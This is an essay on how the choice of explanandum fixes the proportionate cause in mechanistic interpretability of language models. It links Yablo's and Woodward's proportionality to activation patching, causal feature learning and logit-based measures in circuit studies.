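# The grain of the explanandum in explaining language model behaviour

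## What is being explained, and what makes a cause proportionate

An explanation of something a language model does links a cause, usually something inside the model, to the output or behaviour being explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, puts most of its effort into identifying the cause, such as a component or a pattern of numbers. But the effect needs a description too, and any output can be described in several ways. These descriptions differ in grain, which is how finely they divide up the possibilities. A fine-grained description distinguishes two outcomes that differ by a fraction of a point in a score, while a coarse-grained one groups together every reply that turns down a request. The grain chosen for the effect may affect which internal cause explains it best.

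### One reply under five descriptions

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away, and the model replies: "I can't help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is illegal." The reply is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. There are at least five ways to describe what happened.

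| The effect, as described | The why-question | What counts as the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| The logit of the first token, "I" | Why this score and not a slightly lower one? | Only that score |
| The token chosen | Why "I" and not "Sure"? | Any reply that opens with "I" |
| The wording | Why these two sentences and not "Sorry, no"? | Only the same words, whatever their scores |
| The kind of act, a refusal | Why refuse and not comply? | Any refusal, in any words |
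| A standing tendency to refuse | Why does the model usually turn down requests like this? | Any run of replies with the same pattern of refusals |

An answer to one of these questions can fail to answer the others. The token "I" may score highly because chat replies often begin in the first person, which would apply equally to "I'd be glad to help". Explaining the token may therefore explain nothing about the refusal. The numbers inside a model during one conversation are gone when it ends, so whatever explains a tendency has to recur across conversations or be in the model's trained weights.

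The five descriptions also do not fall into a single order from fine to coarse. The full wording determines the first token, which does not determine whether the reply is a refusal. In conversations where the kind of act is a correct answer or a lie, even the full wording may not determine it. The same false sentence is a lie if the model has the right answer and a mistake if it does not. Such an effect is relational because it depends on the question, the facts or the information the model has, as well as on the text.

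Some recent papers on method recommend specifying what is to be explained before looking for a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the level at which to look for a mechanism depends on the phenomenon, so the explanandum must be described precisely enough to show what sort of organisation an explanation must capture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines every mechanistic explanation relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. On that view, the question "why did the model refuse?" is incomplete until someone specifies which requests it covers.

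### What goes on inside the model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard calculation turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which is one reason researchers often work with a logit difference, the logit of one token minus the logit of a chosen alternative. The software around the model then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With random draws, the same logits can produce different tokens on different occasions, so the model's computation determines only how probable each token is.

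A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers at each token's position, and each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position. The numbers the model computes at any internal point are its activations.

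One of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning on its own. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns spread over many units. They can treat the whole list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space, and a point's position along it may stand for a property, such as how harmful a request is. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

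A feature is a learned internal unit that responds to a recognisable property. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of units, using only a few at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" can also mean the property in the world that the unit stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two senses need to be kept apart when identifying causes, because only the internal unit can affect the model's computation.

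Features also come in different grains. An autoencoder can break the same activations into a smaller number of broad units or a larger number of narrow ones, depending on how the experimenter sets it up, and Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt that there is a single true decomposition, and think the useful level depends on the researcher's goal. That is reasonable, but a researcher who already has a particular effect to explain still needs a rule for matching the cause to it, and proportionality is a candidate.

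A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given task. Most current methods for finding circuits explain one specific token, so they start from a fine-grained effect whether or not anyone has argued for that choice.

### Intervening on activations and reading them

To find out whether something inside a model is a cause, researchers change it and watch the output. The most controlled way to do this is patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activations at one point with the saved ones, and measures how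 much the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. She repeats this at other points to find where the landmark's identity makes a difference.

The second prompt determines what she can find. If she takes activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the experiment locates where the model processes language. If one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country, the experiment locates where the model selects which fact to recall. The experimenter therefore fixes the explanandum partly by choosing the prompts and partly by choosing which number to read off at the end.

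Patching activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Replacing them with activations from the run that lacks the behaviour tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two tests as symmetric. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one of them brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact.

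Ablation is a blunter method that removes or neutralises a component or a direction, for example by setting activations to zero or to their average over many texts. The activations on the Colosseum prompt carry several pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it is about the Colosseum and that it states a location. Zeroing the activations disturbs all of these together, so a change in the output does not show which one mattered.

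Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. A common method takes the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average on prompts that it answers. It then scales the difference and adds it to the activations in a new run. If the model refuses more often, the direction has some influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not fully explain the behaviour, since adding the direction may disturb several features at once or work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

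A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's labelled activations, without changing the model, to predict something such as whether a request is harmful. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with harmfulness. Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that a system represents from information that its later computations use. A probe can still suggest where to intervene. If it finds a direction, a researcher can ablate that direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

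Even a successful intervention does not settle the grain of the cause. Suppose that overwriting an entire layer's activations turns a refusal into compliance. The cause of the change could be their exact values, their position along one direction, or a still more general condition that many different activations would meet.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in a 1992 paper on how mental states can cause behaviour when physical states of the brain already seem sufficient to cause it. His best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target. Did she peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red?

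Most people prefer to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet or because it was coloured. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, explains why in *Proportionality* (2021), a short account of an idea he develops in his book *Causation with a Human Face*. Citing scarlet omits a real dependence, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red as well. Woodward distinguishes this from the fault in citing colour in general, which asserts a dependence that does not exist by suggesting that she would peck at a green target.

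Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives two conditions for a cause to fit its effect. The cause should be enough for the effect, meaning that "nothing more was needed", and the effect should require it, meaning that "nothing less would have done". Red is enough for the peck, because once the target is red its exact shade makes no difference. The peck also requires red, because anything less specific, such as being coloured, would not have secured it. Scarlet is enough but not required. The proportionate cause is the most general one that still settles the effect, or settles its probability where chance plays a part, though an exact definition takes more care.

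Yablo's conditions are easy to confuse with the two patching tests because both are described in terms of sufficiency and necessity. The patching tests show whether the behaviour depends on one component given the rest of the network, while Yablo's conditions compare a cause with more and less detailed versions of itself. An activation could pass both patching tests and still, like scarlet in Yablo's example, include detail that the behaviour does not need.

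The preference for general causes needs a limit. Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current" is therefore more general than "a red target" and is still enough to make her peck, but nobody thinks it is a better explanation. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* treats such spurious generality as one of the main challenges to proportionality. One proposed remedy weighs generality against naturalness, which is roughly how far a category marks a real division in the world. Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem, since anyone can put a single label on unrelated activation patterns.

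Philosophers also disagree about what proportionality is a condition on. Some, including Christian List, Peter Menzies and Michael Strevens, make it a condition on causation itself, so that "the scarlet caused the peck" is false. Others, including Woodward, think such a claim can be true but explain less well than its rival, and that proportionality is a virtue explanations have in degrees. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) follows Woodward here. A third group attributes the preference for the rival claim to how people interpret conversation, because a speaker who mentions scarlet implies that the shade mattered.

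According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, the companion survey of theories, people sometimes wrongly attribute the strict view to Yablo, who wrote in 1992 that proportionality should not count as a necessary condition for causation. The mistake is understandable, since he states the principle in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* as a condition that a cause must meet.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raised a problem for the strict view. Suppose a dial gives a reading of 6 at both setting 3 and setting 22, and someone turns it to 3. That setting was not strictly needed for the reading, but it would be strange to deny that it caused it. Woodward accepts the point, and it seems a good reason to treat proportionality as a matter of degree. The question about language models arises whether proportionality is a condition on causation or a virtue of explanations, since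 redescribing the effect may change which causal claim is true on the first view and which explanation is better on the second.

### Redescribing the effect

Sophie's case holds the effect fixed, as a peck, and varies the description of the cause. An older puzzle about causation varies the description of the effect instead. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left. The bite explains why he used his left hand, but not why he pushed the detonator at all, since he would have done that anyway. "He pushed it" and "he pushed it with his left hand" describe the same movement, but explaining them requires different causes.

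The refusal could work in the same way. Suppose the model refuses any request whose activations lie far enough along a direction for harmfulness. That position would be the proportionate cause of the refusal, corresponding to "red", because a question about breaking into a car would produce different activations and still be refused. The same position would be too general to explain the exact wording, because it is equally compatible with the reply "Sorry, no". The proportionate cause of the wording would have to include whatever made the model mention homes and the law, and the proportionate cause of the logit of "I" might have to include much more.

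Redescribing the effect need not change which cause inside the model is proportionate. One internal variable might be proportionate to both the token and the refusal, just as red might explain both that Sophie pecks and that she pecks hard. Only experiments on a particular model can settle whether this is true of it.

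## How the choice of effect fixes the proportionate cause

Yablo's two conditions concern whether a more general or a more detailed cause would have served as well. To apply them to a language model, researchers need a version they can calculate, because the candidate causes are patterns of numbers and the replies come with probabilities. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) supplied one in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* while studying how to find the feature of an image that causes a person, animal or machine to behave in a certain way.

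### The rule

Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, restate the rule as a general account of proportionality. Applied to a language model, it starts from the internal states, meaning all the patterns of activations that could occur at some chosen point in the model. Write x for one such state. The effect, E, is a way of sorting the model's possible outputs into classes, such as refusals and everything else. Two internal states x₁ and x₂ then belong in the same group exactly when

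P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂))

The left side gives the probabilities of the classes in E when someone sets the internal state to x₁. The two sides are equal only if every class has the same probability on both. The resulting groups are the values of the proportionate cause, so stating the cause of a particular output means saying which group the model's state was in.

The "do" in P(E | do(x)) means that the state x is set rather than observed. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain. Similarly, if the harmful requests in a dataset also happen to be long, an activation that tracks length will predict refusal, though overwriting it may have no effect on refusal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention on a network as fixing the activations of chosen units while the rest of the network runs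 as usual. Patching fits this definition, so a researcher can estimate P(E | do(x)) by overwriting the state and reading off the output probabilities.

Interventions on people and animals are harder to carry out than interventions on language models. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from a vanishingly small set of coincidences, states with the same observed probability of the behaviour also have the same probability of producing it under intervention. An experimenter working with people or animals can therefore group states by observation first and then test only one from each group.

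The rule matches Yablo's conditions closely. Eberhardt and colleagues say that a cause has definite effects when, for each of its values, it makes no difference to the effect which underlying state realises that value. This corresponds to Yablo's condition that the cause be enough for the effect. Among the groupings with definite effects, they prefer the coarsest, much as Yablo's other condition rules out unneeded detail. There is only one coarsest grouping, because no grouping with definite effects can put together two states that give different probabilities. Each such grouping is therefore either the rule's grouping or a finer subdivision of it.

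### Four states and four openings

Suppose a model has just read a request, and its state at some layer can take four forms. Each gives different probabilities to four possible openings of the reply.

| Internal state | "I cannot" | "Sorry" | "I can" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x₃ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| x₄ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

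If the effect is the exact opening of the response, no two rows of the table match, so the proportionate cause has four values. If the effect is whether the model refuses, "I cannot" and "Sorry" both count as refusals, so we add their probabilities. For other yes-or-no effects, we add different columns.

| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ |
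| Begins with "I" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | x₁ with x₃, x₂ with x₄ |
| Opens with "Sorry" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | x₁ alone, x₂ alone, x₃ with x₄ |

These groupings predict the results of a patching experiment. If a researcher replaces x₁ with x₃, the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the probability that the reply begins with "I" stays at 0.75. If she measured only whether the reply begins with "I", she would report that the swap had no effect. If she replaces x₁ with x₂ instead, the probability of refusal stays at 0.9, while the probability that the reply begins with "I" falls to 0.25.

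The effect "opens with 'Sorry'" has two classes but divides the states into three groups, because its probability is 0.2, 0.7 or 0.05 depending on the state. A yes-or-no effect can therefore have a cause with many values.

The rule also assigns causes to effects that nobody would think to ask about. For example, the probability of opening with either "I cannot" or "Sure" is 0.75 under x₁ and x₄ and 0.25 under x₂ and x₃, so the rule now groups x₁ with x₄. The calculation doesn't mark this effect as worse than refusal, so the reasons for preferring one effect to another have to come from elsewhere.

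### Coarser effects merge causes and never split them

Changing the effect from the exact opening to "refuses" put some states together and separated none. This happens whenever one effect is a coarsening of another, meaning that each class of the coarser effect is made up of whole classes of the finer one.

Let F be a coarsening of E. The probability of any class f in F is the sum of the probabilities of the classes of E inside it:

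P(f | do(x)) = sum of P(e | do(x)) over every class e inside f

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are in the same group for E. Then P(e | do(x₁)) equals P(e | do(x₂)) for every e, so the two sums are equal. This holds for every f, so x₁ and x₂ are also in the same group for F. Coarsening the effect can therefore merge groups but cannot split one. Eberhardt and colleagues use the same step when they observe that a cause with definite effects on E has definite effects on every coarsening of E.

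The argument does not hold in reverse, because different numbers can have the same sum. For refusal, x₁ gives 0.7 + 0.2 and x₂ gives 0.2 + 0.7, and both sums are 0.9.

Merging is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose the effect has three classes: "I cannot", "Sure", and either of the other two openings. The states then give these probabilities:

- x₁: 0.7, 0.05, 0.25
- x₂: 0.2, 0.05, 0.75
- x₃: 0.05, 0.2, 0.75
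- x₄: 0.05, 0.7, 0.25

This effect is coarser than the exact opening, and all four states still differ. The same cause is proportionate to both effects, so describing an effect more broadly does not by itself show that the explanation must change.

If two states give the same probability to every possible next token, they also give the same probabilities for any coarser description of the next token, so nobody needs to test that description separately. They may still give different probabilities to later tokens, since the next token is only a coarse description of everything the model goes on to write.

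*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives an example from small transformers, the type of network that language models use. In one experiment, the training text came from a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the first bit matters only for the third. After the first bit, the proportionate cause therefore distinguishes "the first bit was 0" from "the first bit was 1" only if the effect is the next two bits rather than just the next one.

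The researchers trained the transformer only to predict the next bit, yet its activations kept such states apart. The arrangement of the activations closely matched the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the process (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). Like a probe, this regression does not show that the model uses the information. But it suggests that a researcher who studies only the next token may treat as the same states whose differences matter to the rest of the reply.

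The proof covers only pairs of effects where one is a coarsening of the other. "Refuses" and "begins with 'I'" are both coarsenings of the exact opening, but neither is a coarsening of the other. Moving between them separates x₁ from x₂ and groups x₁ with x₃.

### Effects and causes that cut across each other

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) simulates an experiment in which two effects can occur separately or together, as can their causes. The simulation presents 100 artificial neurons with images that contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Half of the neurons do not respond to the images. In the other half, a horizontal bar produces a pulse of joint activity and a vertical bar produces a 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8.

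If the effect distinguishes all four responses (pulse, rhythm, both, neither), the cause has four values, one for each combination of bars. Chalupka and colleagues call these the fundamental cause and effect, because they keep all the information about what the images do to the neurons and nothing else. If the effect is only whether a pulse occurs, the cause is the presence of a horizontal bar, and for the rhythm it is the presence of a vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues call these coarser pairs subsidiary causes and effects.

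The presence of a vertical bar does not qualify as a cause of the pulse, because it gives the pulse no definite probability. An image with only a vertical bar never produces a pulse, while an image with both bars produces one with probability 0.8. The same problem arises with the four openings if someone explains a refusal by citing the cause of beginning with "I". That cause groups x₁ with x₃, and the probability of refusal is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. If a researcher put the model into a state in this group to change how often it refuses, the result would depend on which of the two states she produced.

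Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy images and the neurons' responses to them in order to recover the bars from data. Their program grouped the images by their estimated effects and the responses by their estimated causes. The neurons that did not respond to the images produced a rhythm half the time. The program correctly disregarded this rhythm, whereas sorting the recordings by appearance would have split every true class in two.

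A second procedure searches for the subsidiary causes. It goes through every coarsening of the fundamental effect, adds up the probabilities and applies the rule again. The number of coarsenings grows very fast with the number of classes. Four classes can be grouped in 15 ways, counting the one that leaves them all separate, and ten classes in 115,975. Nobody could try every coarsening of a language model's vocabulary, so researchers have to decide in advance which effects to examine.

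Two causes can cut across each other without being separate mechanisms. Evidence that they are separate has to come from how their effects combine. In the simulation they are separate, and an image with both bars produces both responses with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 times 0.8, as expected if each bar works independently. The four openings narrowly fail this test. Under x₁ the model refuses with probability 0.9 and begins with "I" with probability 0.75, so independence would give "I cannot" a probability of 0.675, but the actual probability is 0.7.

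### Why a yes-or-no effect has a one-number cause

The two probabilities of a yes-or-no effect add up to 1, so the probability of "yes" determines both. Two states therefore count as the same cause exactly when they give "yes" the same probability. Chalupka and colleagues define the cause of a yes-or-no behaviour this way, with the probability of the behaviour under manipulation as its value. For any model and behaviour, the proportionate cause of a yes-or-no effect is thus a single number between 0 and 1. An effect with k classes needs at most k − 1 numbers, so the exact opening needs at most three.

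When a researcher finds that one dimension inside a model controls a behaviour such as refusal, the result is simple partly because she asked a yes-or-no question. If she had sorted replies into flat refusals, apologetic refusals, partial help and full help, she might have needed three dimensions to explain the same conversations.

The form of the question does not guarantee that the number corresponds to a position along a direction in activation space. The states with the same probability of refusal form a region of that space, and a direction captures the cause only if these regions consist of flat, parallel slices. They could instead be curved or scattered. Suppose a model refuses when two of its activations are both positive or both negative, and complies otherwise. The cause is still one number, but no direction captures it, because raising the first activation makes refusal more likely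 when the second is positive and less likely when it is negative. Chalupka and colleagues describe the function from an image to its causal value as generally highly nonlinear.

Sutter and colleagues show why a claim of linearity is substantive. To test whether a network carries out a simple algorithm, researchers often choose a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the activations that correspond to a variable between two runs, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps passed the swapping test 100 per cent of the time on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

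It is therefore easy to find some function of the activations that tracks refusal, and the model's own output probability is one. The finding that position along a direction tracks refusal is substantive. It could have been false, since Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

Even for a fixed effect, the same internal variable may not be the proportionate cause in every context. If x covers only some of the activations, such as those at one token's position, the rest of the prompt still affects the reply by other routes, and P(E | do(x)) is an average over prompts. Suppose state a leads to refusal with probability 0.9 on questions about weapons and 0.1 on questions about medicine, and state b does the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions both average 0.5, so grouping states by P(E | do(x)) puts them together, though they have opposite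 effects on each kind of question. If four-fifths of the questions are about weapons, the averages become 0.74 and 0.26, and the states fall into different groups. The proportionate cause therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as the choice of effect, and an average can hide a cause whose effect changes between prompts.

### Choosing a tolerance

The four-state example relies on exactly equal sums. If x₂ gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.71 and "I can" a probability of 0.04, it would lead to refusal with probability 0.91, and the rule would no longer group it with x₁. Such equalities are rare unless something about the system produces them. Chalupka and colleagues note that almost all possible systems have no subsidiary causes, and they take independent ones as a strong sign of separate underlying mechanisms.

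Any two patterns of activations recorded from a real model are likely to give at least slightly different probabilities of refusal. Taken literally, the rule would put nearly every recorded pattern in its own group, and the proportionate cause of a refusal would be hardly more general than the full list of activations. The rule therefore has to allow some difference in probability within a group.

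Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, illustrate the problem with invented figures on smoking. The probability of dying before age 50 is 0.026 for people who smoke Marlboro, 0.024 for people who smoke other brands, and 0.001 for non-smokers. For most purposes the two kinds of smoker belong together, but the rule separates them. Kinney and Watson would instead group causes by their value to someone making a decision. Chalupka and colleagues use a less formal method. Their program first sorts the data into more clusters than it needs, then merges clusters whose probabilities differ by less than a set threshold. When only a few clusters remain, they think it best to merge them by hand.

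Grouping states within a tolerance, unlike grouping them by exact equality, may leave no unique grouping. Suppose three states lead to refusal with probabilities 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and the researcher ignores differences of up to 0.03. The middle state matches both of the others, but they do not match each other, so she has to decide how to group them.

A badly chosen tolerance can also undo the result about coarsening. Suppose a model has 40 possible openings that refuse and 40 that comply. One state gives each refusing opening a probability of 0.02 and each complying opening 0.005. Another gives them 0.01 and 0.015. No opening's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the two states, so a researcher who compares openings one at a time might treat the states as equivalent. But the first leads to refusal with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The small differences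 across the refusing openings add up, so states that counted as equivalent when the effect was the exact opening differ substantially when the effect is refusal, which is coarser.

She can avoid this by measuring the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each output. Grouping outputs can cancel some of these differences but cannot increase their total, so if two states are within the tolerance for a fine effect, they are also within it for every coarser one. In the example the distance is 0.4, the same as the gap in refusal, so she would have seen the difference from the start.

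### Neural causes of movements, mental causes of actions

Philosophers of mind were matching different causes to different descriptions of an effect well before anyone stated the formal rule, because they were trying to solve the exclusion problem. Suppose a belief causes someone to hail a cab, and a brain state realises that belief. The brain state is already sufficient for her arm to move as it does, so the belief seems to play no causal role.

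The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes one response, the dual-explanandum strategy, on which a brain state and a belief explain different properties of an action. When someone hails a cab, her brain state explains the particular way her arm moved, while her belief explains why the movement was an act of hailing a cab, which she could also have done with a different movement. Stueber (2005), in *Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation*, defends the strategy by arguing that psychological and neurobiological explanations do not in general explain the same phenomena.

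The main objection starts from the fact that every action involves some bodily movement. If the brain state causes the movement, and the movement is enough to make it true that she hailed a cab, then the brain state already accounts for the hailing and the belief is again redundant. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, discusses a sharper version from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Kim calls it Edwards's Dictum, after the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that God re-creates the universe at every moment. If what exists at a given moment fully determines that an action is taking place, nothing earlier seems to be needed.

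Vicente (2002), in *The Dual Explanandum Strategy*, sets out what a dualist, who holds that mental events are not physical, would have to show to escape the objection. The physical movement must not be sufficient for the action. The two must also differ in more than their causes, since whether mental events cause anything distinct is the point in dispute. And the two causal chains must not lead to the same effect later. If a cab stops both because someone hailed it and because light from a moving arm reached the driver's eyes, the two explanations compete again, this time over why the cab stopped. Vicente considers these conditions very hard to meet.

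One reply accepts that the hailing has two sufficient conditions, the belief and the brain state, and denies that this is a problem. Because the brain state realises the belief, it is no coincidence that both are sufficient for the same action every time someone acts, as it would be if they were unconnected. Moore adds that the structure of the marble completely determines the present shape of the statue of David, but this does not mean that Michelangelo didn't carve it.

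Moore himself relies on a different reply, based on the causal theory of action, which holds that a movement is an action only if the agent's reasons or intentions caused it. If a patient's leg jerks in a reflex and hits the doctor, she has not performed the action of kicking him, even if her leg moved exactly as it would have in a deliberate kick. Moore compares this to sunburn. An identical burn from a tanning lamp is not a sunburn, because the sun did not cause it.

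The comparison gives good reason to think that movements and actions are different effects, but it appears to fail Vicente's second demand, because they differ in their causes. Someone who doubts that intentions cause anything can accept Moore's definition of an action and conclude that there are no actions.

The first reply is enough for the four openings. State x₁ fixes the probabilities of the openings, and therefore the probability of refusal. Citing the group that contains x₁ and x₂ adds the information that x₂ would have made refusal equally likely, but the group is not a second cause acting alongside x₁. The dual-explanandum strategy also has to assume that two descriptions of an effect need different causes, which the formal rule leaves open. For example, the three-class effect described earlier had the same cause as the exact opening.

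Moore's reply bears more on relational effects such as lying. Two internal states could give identical probabilities to every possible text and still differ in how often the text would be a lie. The coarsening result does not rule this out, because it covers classes of texts, and the text alone does not determine whether it is a lie. To apply the rule, a researcher has to define the effect over the text together with whatever else determines whether it is a lie. If that includes the internal state she is changing, her intervention can turn a mistake into a lie without changing the text, much as the source of a burn determines whether it is a sunburn.

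## One predicted word measured in several ways

A single next word is a simpler effect than a lie, because we can identify it from the text alone. Researchers have still measured it in at least six ways, often on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes this one with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

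Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model does this in 2022. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises the Wang account as a short algorithm: find the two names, detect the one that occurs twice, and predict the other. Most of the computation happens in attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, and 26 of the model's 144 heads belong to the circuit. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal against the repeated name. Later heads, known as name movers, use this signal to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on more than 99 per cent of such sentences. The average difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the repeated one.

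### Six measures of one word

| Measure | The why-question | What leaves the measure unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | Why does "Mary" have this score? | Any change to the scores of other words |
| Logit difference | Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | Adding the same amount to both names |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | Why is "Mary" this likely, counting changes as ratios? | Any reshuffling of probability among other words |
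| Probability of "Mary" | Why is "Mary" this likely, counting changes in percentage points? | The same |
| Whether "Mary" ranks first | Why "Mary" and not some other word? | Any change that keeps "Mary" in front |
| KL divergence from the original output | Why this whole spread of probabilities? | Only adding the same amount to every logit, if the output has not yet changed |

The KL divergence compares two complete sets of probabilities. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability after an intervention, the divergence is the sum of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over every token. It is zero only when the two sets are identical.

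The measures differ in which internal states count as having the same effect, which determines the proportionate cause, and in how large a given change looks. Probability and log-probability differ only in the second way, because each can be calculated from the other. In principle they give the same cause, but researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and changing the scale can move a component across that threshold.

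To see how the first kind of difference arises, suppose "Mary" has a logit of 4, "John" has a logit of 1, and all other words together weigh as much as one word with a logit of 3. The probability of "Mary" is 0.71. If a researcher removes a head that was adding 2 to both names' logits, the logit difference is still 3, but the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.27. The head therefore helps make "Mary" likely, but it has no effect on whether "Mary" is more likely than "John".

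### Why Mary rather than John

Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. A good answer cites something that favours one alternative over the other and leaves out whatever favours both equally. The dog's bite explained the terrorist's choice of hand but not the push itself. Whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name at this point helps explain why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the", but not why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

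The logit difference measures this contrast. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John", so it determines the probability of "Mary" given that the next word is one of the two. The other fifty thousand or so tokens are not part of the explanandum. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count this as an advantage. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names and argue that it should not be part of the circuit for this task, however important it is. They are right if the question is why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but an explanation of why it wrote "Mary" at all should include the head.

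A contrast can also be between groups of words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version of the measure for verb agreement that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural ones. This differs somewhat from measuring the coarser effect "the next word is a singular verb", whose probability is the sum of the singular verbs' probabilities. In a sum of logits, a drop of 1 for a verb the model would never produce counts as much as a drop of 1 for the most probable verb.

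Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a contrastive measure can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. Suppose "Mary" leads the other name by 3 on the original prompt and by −3 on a second prompt where the names have swapped roles. Researchers usually rescale the lead so that −3 counts as no recovery and 3 as full recovery. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the lead to 0 and so score 50 per cent. Researchers can catch this error by checking the two logits separately.

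Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, because the logits are roughly a linear function of the components' summed outputs. A head that always adds 1 to the logit lead of "Mary" over the other candidate scores 1 whatever the other heads do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the existing lead. With only two candidate words, adding 2 to the lead raises that probability by 46 percentage points if the lead was −1, and by 4 points if it was 3.

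This is a good reason to use the logit difference when searching for components. It is a weaker reason to treat the logit difference as the effect that needs explaining, because that means choosing a description of the effect by how neatly the candidate causes add up. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves say that accuracy is in some sense what researchers care about. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, adopts the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's advice but adds that no choice is perfect and that "the metric defines the task".

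### Results that change with the measure

Zhang and Nanda compared the measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched the multi-layer perceptrons at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

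| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

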